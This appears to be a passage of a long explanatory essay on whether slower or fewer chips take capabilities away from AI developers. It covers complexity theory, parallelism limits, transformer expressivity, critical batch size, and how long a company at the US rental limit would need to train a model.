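At a tenth of full speed, even the quickest procedure takes 20 seconds. It misses the deadline, and in the column with a penalty per second, the penalty would exceed the gain, so the agent does best not to start. In the last column, the machine's speed doesn't matter.

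Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, usually treat a machine k times faster as equivalent to k times more running time. Russell and Subramanian point out that this fails when the value of an action depends on when it happens. Giving the program k times longer does not help if the next letter has already arrived. The two would be equivalent only if the whole environment slowed down as well, which they dismiss as unrealistic.

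### The time hierarchy theorem

A good programmer can partly make up for a slow machine, as Grinberg did on the 4004, but for some problems no programmer can speed up the program beyond a certain limit. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) proved that such limits exist for multitape Turing machines in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*.

Write DTIME(T(n)) for the set of yes-or-no problems that some such machine can solve in at most a constant times T(n) steps, for every input of length n. The time hierarchy theorem, in its original form, is

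if T(n)² / U(n) → 0 as n grows, then DTIME(T(n)) ⊊ DTIME(U(n))

The symbol ⊊ means that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and at least one more problem. So with enough extra time, machines can solve problems that no machine can solve within the shorter limit. (T and U must be functions that a machine can use to time itself, as common ones like n² and 2^n are.) A year later, Hennie and Stearns replaced T(n)² with T(n) log T(n), so a much smaller increase in time is enough.

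If T(n) = n² and U(n) = n^5, then T(n)²/U(n) = n^4/n^5 = 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Some problem can therefore be solved in about n^5 steps, but no program solves it in n² steps, or even in 1,000n² steps.

The proof starts with a list of all programs that finish within time T. A new machine simulates each program long enough to get one of its answers, then gives the opposite answer. It differs from every program on the list in at least one answer, so it cannot be on the list, but it does finish within the longer time U. It needs the extra time because it has a fixed number of tapes, while some of the programs it simulates use many more, and moving their contents around can square the number of steps.

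A time budget here is a rule for how many steps a program may spend on an input of a given size. For any such budget, there are solvable problems that no program can solve within it, however clever, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham also argued in 1965 that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others, just as some are intrinsically uncomputable.

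This supports the view that ability depends on time, but it has little bearing on slow chips. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that multiplying the time by a constant does not change which problems can be solved. A machine with a larger alphabet can pack two squares of tape into one and do two steps' work in a single step, so making a machine two or a hundred times faster adds no new problems. They concluded that their classes do not depend on the speed of a machine's components. The theorem also concerns inputs of every length, so it cannot rule out a quick answer to one particular question, which a program might have stored in a table.

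The problem the proof constructs is also artificial. For many problems people care about, nobody has proved that they need a lot of time. The best-known case is the conjecture P ≠ NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n^5. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open question.

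### Constant and exponential slowdowns

A chip that runs every program a hundred times slower, however large the input, has a constant slowdown. An exponential slowdown grows with the size of the input, for instance doubling with each extra unit. Aaronson compares exponential gaps to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

An ordinary computer simulating a quantum computer is exponentially slower, at least with the general methods known today. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. To describe the state of n qubits, an ordinary computer generally needs 2^n numbers, one for each string of n zeros and ones, and a single step of the quantum computer can change all of them. The table assumes an ordinary computer that updates 10^12 of these numbers per second.

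| Qubits | Numbers to update | Time to imitate one quantum step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10^9 | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 19 minutes |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 13 days |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 40 billion years |

Storing the numbers for 50 qubits would take 18 petabytes, at 16 bytes per number. A programmer can avoid storing them by recomputing them as needed, but the time still grows exponentially.

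Aaronson notes that quantum and ordinary machines can compute exactly the same functions, and that the choice between them changes the running time by at most an exponential factor. Deutsch could therefore call this a difference in speed. But an ordinary computer would need forty billion years for a single step, about three times the age of the universe, so it seems strained to call it merely slower at this task. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because ordinary computers have shortcuts for certain quantum programs and nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on a related gap. A large enough quantum computer could factor huge numbers quickly, whereas the best known method for ordinary computers takes time that grows almost exponentially.

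A limit on AI chips slows a company's computing only by a constant factor. The chips that the American rule counts are all ordinary, non-quantum machines, so the slowdown from having fewer of them does not grow with the size of the problem. Aaronson thinks small constant gaps, such as n steps against 2n, depend too much on the details of technology to have much philosophical significance, but export officials regulate those details.

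A constant slowdown matters least for exponential problems. The next table gives the largest problem a machine can finish in one second at each of two speeds.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | At 10^12 steps per second | At 10^14 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| n² | 1 million | 10 million |
| n^5 | 251 | 630 |
| 2^n | 39 | 46 |

On a problem that needs n steps, a machine that is a hundred times slower can handle inputs only a hundredth as large in the same time. On a problem that needs 2^n steps, its largest input is seven units smaller, and even the faster machine can handle only small inputs. So the astronomical numbers do little to show that a shortage of chips takes an ability away, and any argument that it does has to rest on deadlines.

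### Ten million tokens, with and without a deadline

Suppose a language model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, which is typical of a model with about a hundred billion weights. A difficult task takes it ten million tokens of reasoning, trial and correction. The total is

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

At an effective speed of 10^12 FLOP/s, meaning the speed after all losses, this takes about 23 days. At 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of an H100's peak, it takes about 5.6 hours.

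The faster figure requires 500 tokens per second, which may be too fast for a single chain of reasoning, where each token depends on the ones before it. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the limit for a large model on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. A matrix multiplication that uses the chip well takes at least 100 microseconds, and each token requires about 200 of them in sequence, so the limit is about 50 tokens per second, or 20 milliseconds per token. Newer chips and smaller models are faster. At 50 tokens per second, a single chain of ten million tokens takes about 56 hours. Finishing in 5.6 hours would require splitting the task into ten chains that run in parallel.

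Now suppose attackers have broken into a company's network and need two days to find and copy its customer records. The company's model has to trace what they did and work out how to shut them out. If it takes 5.6 hours, it finishes with more than 42 hours to spare. If it takes 23 days, it finishes three weeks after the attackers have taken the records, and its analysis, though correct, comes too late to protect them. If the task cannot be split up, even the faster machine finishes about eight hours late.

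Finding a mathematical proof is different, because a proof is just as valid after 23 days as after 5.6 hours. A slow machine can still find one if the number of steps is feasible, though with a bad method it may not be. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by trying every string of that length. Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, with 2^1,000 strings to check, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished. A machine a thousand times faster could extend the search by only ten symbols in the same time. A better method helps far more here than a faster chip, because a language model that proposes promising steps, with a program to check them, may find a proof that this search would never reach.

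Tasks without a deadline can also acquire one. If a mathematician needs a hundred successive attempts, each building on what went wrong in the last, the slower machine takes over six years and the faster one 23 days. Few people would wait six years, and someone else may publish the proof in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian give this risk, for researchers who keep polishing a paper, as an example of a deadline that arrives without warning.

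### Who decides how long is too long?

In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the value of an outcome is external to the agent and belongs to the problem the designer has to solve. Studying the machine alone therefore cannot show that it is too slow.

Sometimes physics sets the time limit. Dennett gives the example of missile defense, imagining someone who insists that the right control software could definitely be written, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. In chess, the organizers set the limit. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997 chess programs on consumer hardware could play like the best humans only with vastly more thinking time, while Deep Blue, on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under normal conditions. Whether a home computer of 1997 could play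 world-class chess depends on how much time it was allowed.

In a contest, how quickly a program must finish depends on how fast the opponent is. If the attackers in the example also had to use a machine a hundred times slower, their two days would become two hundred, and the company's 23 days would be soon enough. A limit on chips that applies equally to both sides of such a contest may not hurt either, while a limit on only one side can decide the outcome.

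A slow machine can also do much of its work in advance. The company could have spent the 23 days looking for weaknesses in its own network, so that its model had only a short calculation left when the attackers came. Training a model is this kind of preparation, since months of computing go into weights that later produce answers in seconds. Slowness removes an ability only when the work cannot start early, the answer loses its value before the machine can finish, and no faster program gives a good enough answer.

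Officials who limit chips also have to decide how long a delay they need. A year's delay is enough to keep a rival a year behind, but if the goal is to prevent a dangerous capability from ever appearing, it gives them one more year to find another way.

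## The view that more chips cannot replace steps in sequence

One processor can always do the work of a thousand if given roughly a thousand times as long. But a thousand processors running a program written for one may finish a thousand times faster or hardly any faster, depending on the program.

Extra processors help very little with repeated squaring. Each step squares a number, divides by 77 and passes the remainder to the next step. Starting from 2, the chain runs 4, 16, 25, 9, and each squaring has to wait for the one before. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, several processors can share the work inside one squaring, but nobody knows how to start the next one early. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using such chains as time locks, to seal a message until a chosen date. Rivest published a puzzle of this kind in 1999 and expected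 it to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after some three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A rival group was close behind him, using a specially configured chip that needed only about two months because it took each of the same steps faster.

Anyone who knows the prime factors of the divisor, here 7 and 11, can also skip to a distant point in the chain with a few multiplications. Depth is therefore a property of a method, and a problem requires only as many sequential steps as the method with the fewest.

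### Amdahl's law

Most programs have some parts that can run in parallel and some that cannot. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl took up this mixture in a defense of the single fast computer, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. For over a decade, he complained, "prophets" had held that only linking many computers together could bring really significant advances. The law that bears his name concerns a program that spends a fraction f of its time on steps that only one processor can take. If p processors divide the rest perfectly, then

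speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / p)

With a serial share of 5%, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, an example Saylor Academy also uses. The table applies the formula to a program that takes 20 hours on one processor.

| Processors | Speed-up | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1 hour 1 minute |
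| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1 hour |

With a thousand processors, the average processor is busy less than 2% of the time. If a program has W operations in total (its work) and its longest chain of dependent operations has length D (its depth), the speed-up cannot exceed W / D. Brent's bound guarantees that a well-organized program on p processors takes at most twice the larger of W / p and D.

Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size, but owners of large machines rarely keep it the same. Suppose the serial hour is spent setting up a weather simulation and the other 19 hours calculating the weather at each point on a map. Someone with a hundred times as many processors may well want a map with a hundred times as many points. The parallel part then grows to 1,900 hours while the serial part stays at one, so the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 20 to 1,901. The ceiling would rise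 less if the serial part also grew with the problem. AI developers have similarly used new chips to train larger models on more text.

### NC and P

Complexity theorists therefore ask how the depth of a problem grows with its size. P, the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, contains a class called NC. A problem is in NC if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in polylogarithmic time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Summing a list of numbers is in NC because processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes twenty rounds for a million numbers.

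Everything in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate polynomially many and still finish in polynomial time. Nearly all experts believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. Their evidence comes from the P-complete problems. Any problem in P can be translated into any P-complete problem, and the translation itself runs quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, the standard book on the subject, report that algorithm designers have failed to find such a method.

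The best-known P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, given a 0 or 1 at each input. One processor can work through the gates in order. Many processors can evaluate gates at the same time if those gates do not depend on each other, but the gates may form one long chain, each depending on the one before.

In their lecture slides *An Introduction to Parallel Computation and P-Completeness Theory*, Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (2009) call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but has no NC algorithm. More chips can still speed up such a problem a great deal. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, discuss Rule 110, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones takes its next value from itself and its two neighbors according to eight fixed cases. Predicting one cell after N rows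 is P-complete. The obvious method updates about N² cells, or a trillion for a million rows. But all the cells in a row can change at once, so only a million steps must happen in sequence, and enough processors can cut the time by a factor of about a million. If P and NC differ, no reasonable number of processors can bring a million steps down to a few hundred for problems like this as they grow.

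### What a transformer can compute in a single pass

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token of a text as a list of numbers and send all the lists through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer first adds information from other lists to each list, an operation called attention, and then transforms each list separately. A layer can process all the lists at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel work without adding layers.

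Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least a certain number of them are 1. TC0 lies inside NC.

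Their proof assumes that the number of digits in each of the model's values grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Any function of so few digits fits into a lookup table of polynomial size, which a circuit of fixed depth can read. Attention also adds up contributions from every position, which threshold gates can do at fixed depth. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute each layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) later extended the result to much higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

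If TC0 is smaller than P, as most experts believe, no transformer can solve a P-complete problem exactly in a single pass at every input size. One such problem is deciding whether a long list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism itself, and that any design as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have a similar limit. They call this speculative. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not rule out a large model that solves every case of a practical size.

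The TC0 limit on a single pass does not cover a model that reads its own output, which is how language models normally produce text. Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks where each cup ends up. Theorists conjecture that the general version of this problem lies outside TC0. A model can avoid this difficulty by writing down the arrangement after every move, because each pass then has to apply only one move to the last arrangement written. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

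*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In effect, the model writes down the value of one gate at a time, and each later pass looks up the values it needs. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems.

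These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. Li and colleagues therefore trained transformers on four artificial tasks. One was addition with remainders, which is easy to do in parallel, and even a one-layer model could handle its simplest version. The other three were rearrangements like those of the cups, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem. Models needed very many layers for these three or failed altogether unless they wrote out steps, in which case a small minimum number of layers was enough.

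The cup problem is in NC. Processors can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so track a million moves in twenty levels. A transformer can therefore lack the depth for a problem that a parallel computer can solve easily.

These limits depend on the model's design and how people run it, not on the chip. An H100 and a 486 running one pass of the same transformer compute the same function, apart from rounding. That pass stays within TC0 on a faster chip, but a chain of thought can go beyond TC0 even on the 486, given enough memory and time.

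### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues use these results to support a broader claim. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that for many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more steps in sequence.

They illustrate it with Sudoku, the puzzle of filling a grid so that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver needs a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

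The Sudoku illustration is weak evidence. Some of the work on a hard puzzle can run in parallel, because processors can try different digits in the same blank at the same time. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is also among the hardest problems in NP, where the main difficulty is the number of possibilities. Liu and colleagues say their hypothesis applies most directly to problems in P, because beyond P the exponential amount of computation matters more than serial depth.

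Physical simulation is a better example. Colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a method that quickly predicted every such system in parallel could also quickly predict the result of every program. The paper also lists mathematical questions, because solving one often means computing a graph of quantities that depend on earlier ones, much as in the circuit value problem. But a typical school problem has only a handful of such steps, which a model with dozens of layers may complete in one pass, so the theory becomes relevant when the chains are long.

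Some experiments support this view. The paper cites a test on controlling a simulated humanoid body, in which networks with eight layers of 256 units did better than networks with four layers of 4,096 units. The deeper networks have only about a hundredth as many connections between their layers, so they need far less arithmetic per pass. Studies of language models have also found gains from longer reasoning, which adds serial steps.

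The paper's new theorem concerns diffusion models, which generate many of today's AI images. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of sequential steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step uses a network in TC0, the whole process can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The process approaches its final result so quickly that, for an output of fixed size, a fixed number of steps comes close enough to settle a yes-or-no answer. Each step has fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed. Extra steps soon stop helping in practice too. The paper cites a diffusion language model that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network, and it does not apply if the output becomes more complex as the problem grows.

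The paper acknowledges two further limits to the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns worst cases, so a parallel method may handle most cases in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. Neural weather models, for instance, produce useful forecasts even though they often advance six hours at a time, while conventional simulations advance by minutes.

### How chips influence the choice of design

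If these limits come from the design of models, a developer could choose a more serial design, but the available chips affect that choice. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks were held back for decades because they were poorly suited to the available hardware. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust the weights. But the ordinary processors of the time had to fetch data through one narrow channel between processor and memory, which made the large matrix multiplications in neural networks very slow. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at these multiplications.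 In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

The old computers could have run the same algorithms, because universal machines are equivalent, but each result would have taken years, and many researchers worked on other ideas instead. Hooker argues that specialized chips now make it even harder to depart from mainstream designs. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that today's chips suit transformers so well that developers may neglect other designs, such as diffusion models for text. The theorem on diffusion implies that those models would not supply the missing depth.

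Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, and each step starts from the result of the last, so their depth grows with the length of the text. This also makes them slow to train on parallel chips, whereas a transformer can process every token of a training passage at once. Hardware therefore helped bring about the shallow single pass that Merrill and Sabharwal analyzed. It is hard to say how much hardware decided the matter, and Hooker concedes that nobody can easily check whether an idea would have won on different machines.

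### Updates in sequence

Training also has depth, because its updates happen in sequence. A developer can reduce the number of updates by putting more examples into each batch. How far can larger batches reduce it?

Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error fastest. A batch gives only an estimate of it, as a poll does of public opinion. In a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch allows an update to make almost twice the progress. In a very large batch, the estimate is already nearly exact and more examples hardly improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the progress that the best possible update makes with a batch of size B:

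ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

ΔL_max is the progress with an exact gradient, and B_noise measures how much the gradient varies from example to example compared with its own size. When B equals B_noise, an update makes half the maximum progress. Averaging over a whole run gives a relation between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of performance:

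(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of updates that could be enough, even with enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest number of examples that could be enough, even with tiny batches. No run achieves both. As S approaches S_min, the first bracket approaches zero, so the second must grow without limit. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min.

Suppose S_min is 100,000 updates and E_min is 200 billion tokens, so the critical batch size is 2 million tokens. All the runs in the table reach the same performance.

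| Batch size, in tokens | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 220 billion |
| 2 million | 200,000 | 400 billion |
| 20 million | 110,000 | 2.2 trillion |
| 200 million | 101,000 | 20.2 trillion |

At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 1, and the run needs twice the minimum of each quantity. Using ten times as many chips to increase the batch size from there to 20 million tokens cuts the number of sequential updates by 45% but multiplies the work by 5.5. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining updates by only 8%.

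McCandlish and colleagues found that most of their training runs fitted this curve well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Batches can be larger for difficult tasks and in later stages of training, when the gradient is smaller compared with the noise.

Later measurements have kept the idea of a critical batch size but changed some details. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of two language models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained each a little further with various batch sizes. The largest batch size that did not noticeably worsen the result was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The team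 then trained a 1-billion-weight model while increasing the batch size, and reached a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. They also found that the 2018 noise measure underestimates the critical size by several orders of magnitude for these models.

The critical size seems to depend on the amount of training data much more than on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that earlier researchers had fitted to experiments, with D for the number of training tokens:

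critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

For 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test with that amount of data in which even batches of 2 million tokens did almost no harm, so the law's estimate may be too low for some training methods. If the law holds, the number of updates at the critical size grows as D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens. A run with a hundred times as much data would then need only about 11.5 times as many updates, and additional chips could do most of the extra work.

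*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) raises a problem with the 2018 formula, which implies that a developer who wants to use as few tokens as possible should train on one example at a time. In practice, the best batch size with AdamW, a widely used method of updating the weights, is much larger and grows with the amount of data. Schaipp's formula, which has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates, reproduces this pattern. But when Schaipp fitted it to one large collection of runs, it implied that a big enough model could predict text with no error, which cannot be right. Schaipp also notes that Muon, a newer method of updating the weights, allows larger batches. The depth of training therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data, and it may fall further.

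### A chip fifty times faster per step

Training could also become more serial. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what this would mean for companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars on GPUs. Someone might find a recurrent design that beats the transformer, or a better method of calculating updates that cannot be split across many machines. Training might come to consist of billions of tiny updates, each on a single well-chosen example. A run might then be able to use only a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, and the rest of the data center would not help.

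In this situation, the developer with the shortest time per step would finish first. Gwern imagines a chip that completes an update in 1 millisecond where the best GPU takes 50. If the owner of the faster chip trained for half a year, competitors with GPUs would need 25 years for the same run. He mentions Cerebras, a company that makes very large single chips. Cerebras reports that one of them cut an iteration of a linear equation solver from about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster to 28, a factor of about 70. Liu and colleagues also call for chips that finish each step sooner, and give a Cerebras machine as an example.

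Gwern puts the probability of such a shift at under 25%. One reason for doubt is that half a year of 1-millisecond updates comes to about 16 billion, whereas he describes current language models as training on hundreds of thousands of large batches. The 25-year figure also depends on competitors keeping their old chips and finding no way to run the steps in parallel. He expects them to buy fast serial chips of their own, accept a very inefficient parallel version, or give up. The case still shows that a company can own far more chips than a rival and be unable to catch up.

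### Equal totals, different depths

Liu and colleagues complain that scaling research usually reports computation as a single number of FLOP, as though wide (parallel) and deep (sequential) computations were interchangeable. Operation thresholds also count only total operations, without separating the two kinds.

Two hypothetical training runs each use 10^26 FLOP on a model with a trillion weights. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is enough for about 16.7 trillion tokens. One run uses batches of 32 million tokens and the other uses batches of 1 million. Both batch sizes are below the critical size that the fitted law gives for this much data, so the two models should turn out about equally good. The example assumes that each update takes at least one second, however many chips share it.

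| | Batches of 32 million tokens | Batches of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Updates in sequence | 520,000 | 16.7 million |
| Shortest possible time | 6 days | 193 days |
| H100s needed for that time, at peak speed | about 190,000 | about 6,000 |
| Time on 758 H100s, at peak speed | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

The first run could finish in a week, while the second needs more than half a year no matter how many chips it uses. On 758 H100s, roughly the American limit on what a Chinese company can rent, the two runs take the same time, because the arithmetic for even the smaller batch takes 8 seconds, longer than the one-second minimum. The total amount of arithmetic limits a developer with few chips, and depth becomes the limit only for a developer with many.

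A very serial run might not reach the thresholds. A hundred H100s working at peak speed for half a year, as in Gwern's scenario, perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. This is about a sixth of the European threshold and less than a sixtieth of the Californian one, so the run would fall below both even if nobody with slower chips could repeat it in under 25 years.

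## How long a limited machine would take to train a model

A hardware threshold does not rule out any computation, so its effect depends on how long people are willing to wait. People can agree on how long a company with few chips would need to train a model and still disagree about what follows. Those who think hardware changes only speed can say the company will eventually get its model, while those who think a computation that is too slow is effectively impossible will ask whether the company would ever start such a long run.

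### What 12 million TPP can do in a year

The American limit on rented chips, 12 million TPP, equals about 758 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. In a training cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for what they achieve. The 758 chips then deliver

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s,

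or about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. The table gives the time that different numbers of H100s need to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian one of 10^26.

| H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 years | 8,000 years |
| 100 | 8 years | 80 years |
| 758 | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

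A single H100 would take more than 700 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, even if it had enough memory for the model. The 758 chips would take about a year, which is roughly how long some companies leave between major models. They would take a decade to reach the Californian threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, and the 758 chips would take four years to do the same.

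The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have allowed more. According to National Law Review, a customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Chips with that much TPP reach 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

These times change if the developer uses shorter numbers. At the same TPP, most AI chips perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

| Bit length | Speed at 12 million TPP and 40% utilization | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
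|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.0 × 10^17 per second | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 8 | 6.0 × 10^17 per second | 6.3 months | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^18 per second | 3.2 months | 2.6 years |

The H100 cannot do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but the newer B200 can. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, so developers keep the most sensitive steps at 16 or 32 bits, which makes the real saving smaller than the table shows. The middle row is still realistic, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 largely with 8-bit multiplications.

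All these figures are for the chips in one data center at the limit. A Chinese company may also own chips at home or rent from several unconnected centers.

### Why a later start can beat a longer run

A company at the limit could let its chips run for ten years, but a training run started later with better methods, whether by a competitor or by the company itself, would probably overtake the first one.

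To compare the two plans, it helps to count operations by what they achieve. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a third of the operations, each operation is worth three of the old ones. Researchers call the adjusted total effective compute. Suppose that the effective compute a developer gets per unit of time grows as e^(gt), that a run keeps the methods it starts with, and that it must finish by a fixed date T. A run that starts at time S then collects

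F(S) = C e^(gS) (T − S),

where C is the effective compute per unit of time today. Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Differentiating with respect to S gives

dF/dS = C e^(gS) [g(T − S) − 1],

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. So the best run lasts 1/g, whatever the number of chips. Put another way, postponing a run of length L by one day loses a fraction 1/L of its time but makes every remaining day more productive by a fraction g. Waiting pays as long as L is greater than 1/g. If the deadline is already closer than that, the developer should start at once.

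For most developers, g includes better chips and bigger budgets. A company at the American limit gains little from either, because a faster chip uses up more of the 12 million TPP. Its gains come mainly from better algorithms, which the research organization Epoch AI estimates improve about threefold a year. Then g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the best training length is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. In that time the 758 chips perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, slightly less than the European threshold.

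The next table applies this to a company at the limit that wants the best possible model two years from now.

| Start after | Length of the run | Effective compute, in months of computing with today's methods | Operations actually performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 24 months | 24.0 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 31.2 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 36.0 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
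| 13.1 months | 10.9 months | 36.2 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 31.2 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 21 months | 3 months | 20.5 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

An 18-month run still gets 86% of the best result, so results decline only gradually past the 11-month optimum. The optimum also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Epoch's range of twofold to sixfold a year puts the best length anywhere from 17 months down to 7. The run that starts today crosses the European threshold but produces a worse model than the 11-month run, which stays below it.

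*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers the case where the amount of work is fixed instead of the finish date. It assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so a team with a fixed budget can finish some calculations sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer. The best run length is again 1/g, here 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months. A calculation that would take less than that on today's computer should start immediately. One that would take 41 months finishes about three months sooner if the team waits a year before buying a computer and starting.

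If N is the time the job would take at today's rate, and N is longer than 1/g, the earliest possible finish comes after

(1/g) × (1 + ln(gN)).

For a model worth 10^26 of today's operations, N is 10.6 years on the 758 chips. With a threefold gain each year, the formula gives 3.1 years instead of the decade in the first table, provided that the company learns of new methods as they appear. The company would wait a little over two years and then train for 11 months, performing fewer than 10^25 operations in all.

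### Improving a run midway

The result 1/g depends above all on the assumption that a run cannot adopt improvements once it has begun. If it could adopt each one on the day it appeared, at no cost, the effective compute would be

∫ C e^(gt) dt, from S to T = (C/g) (e^(gT) − e^(gS)),

which only gets smaller as S grows. The company should then start at once. In the two-year example it would collect the equivalent of 87 months of today's computing, compared with 36 for the best run that cannot change.

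Real runs lie in between. Developers save the weights at regular intervals, so they can stop and resume with other chips, better data or a new way of calculating updates. Changing the design of the network is harder because the weights fit the old design, but companies do build new models from old ones. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) built GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

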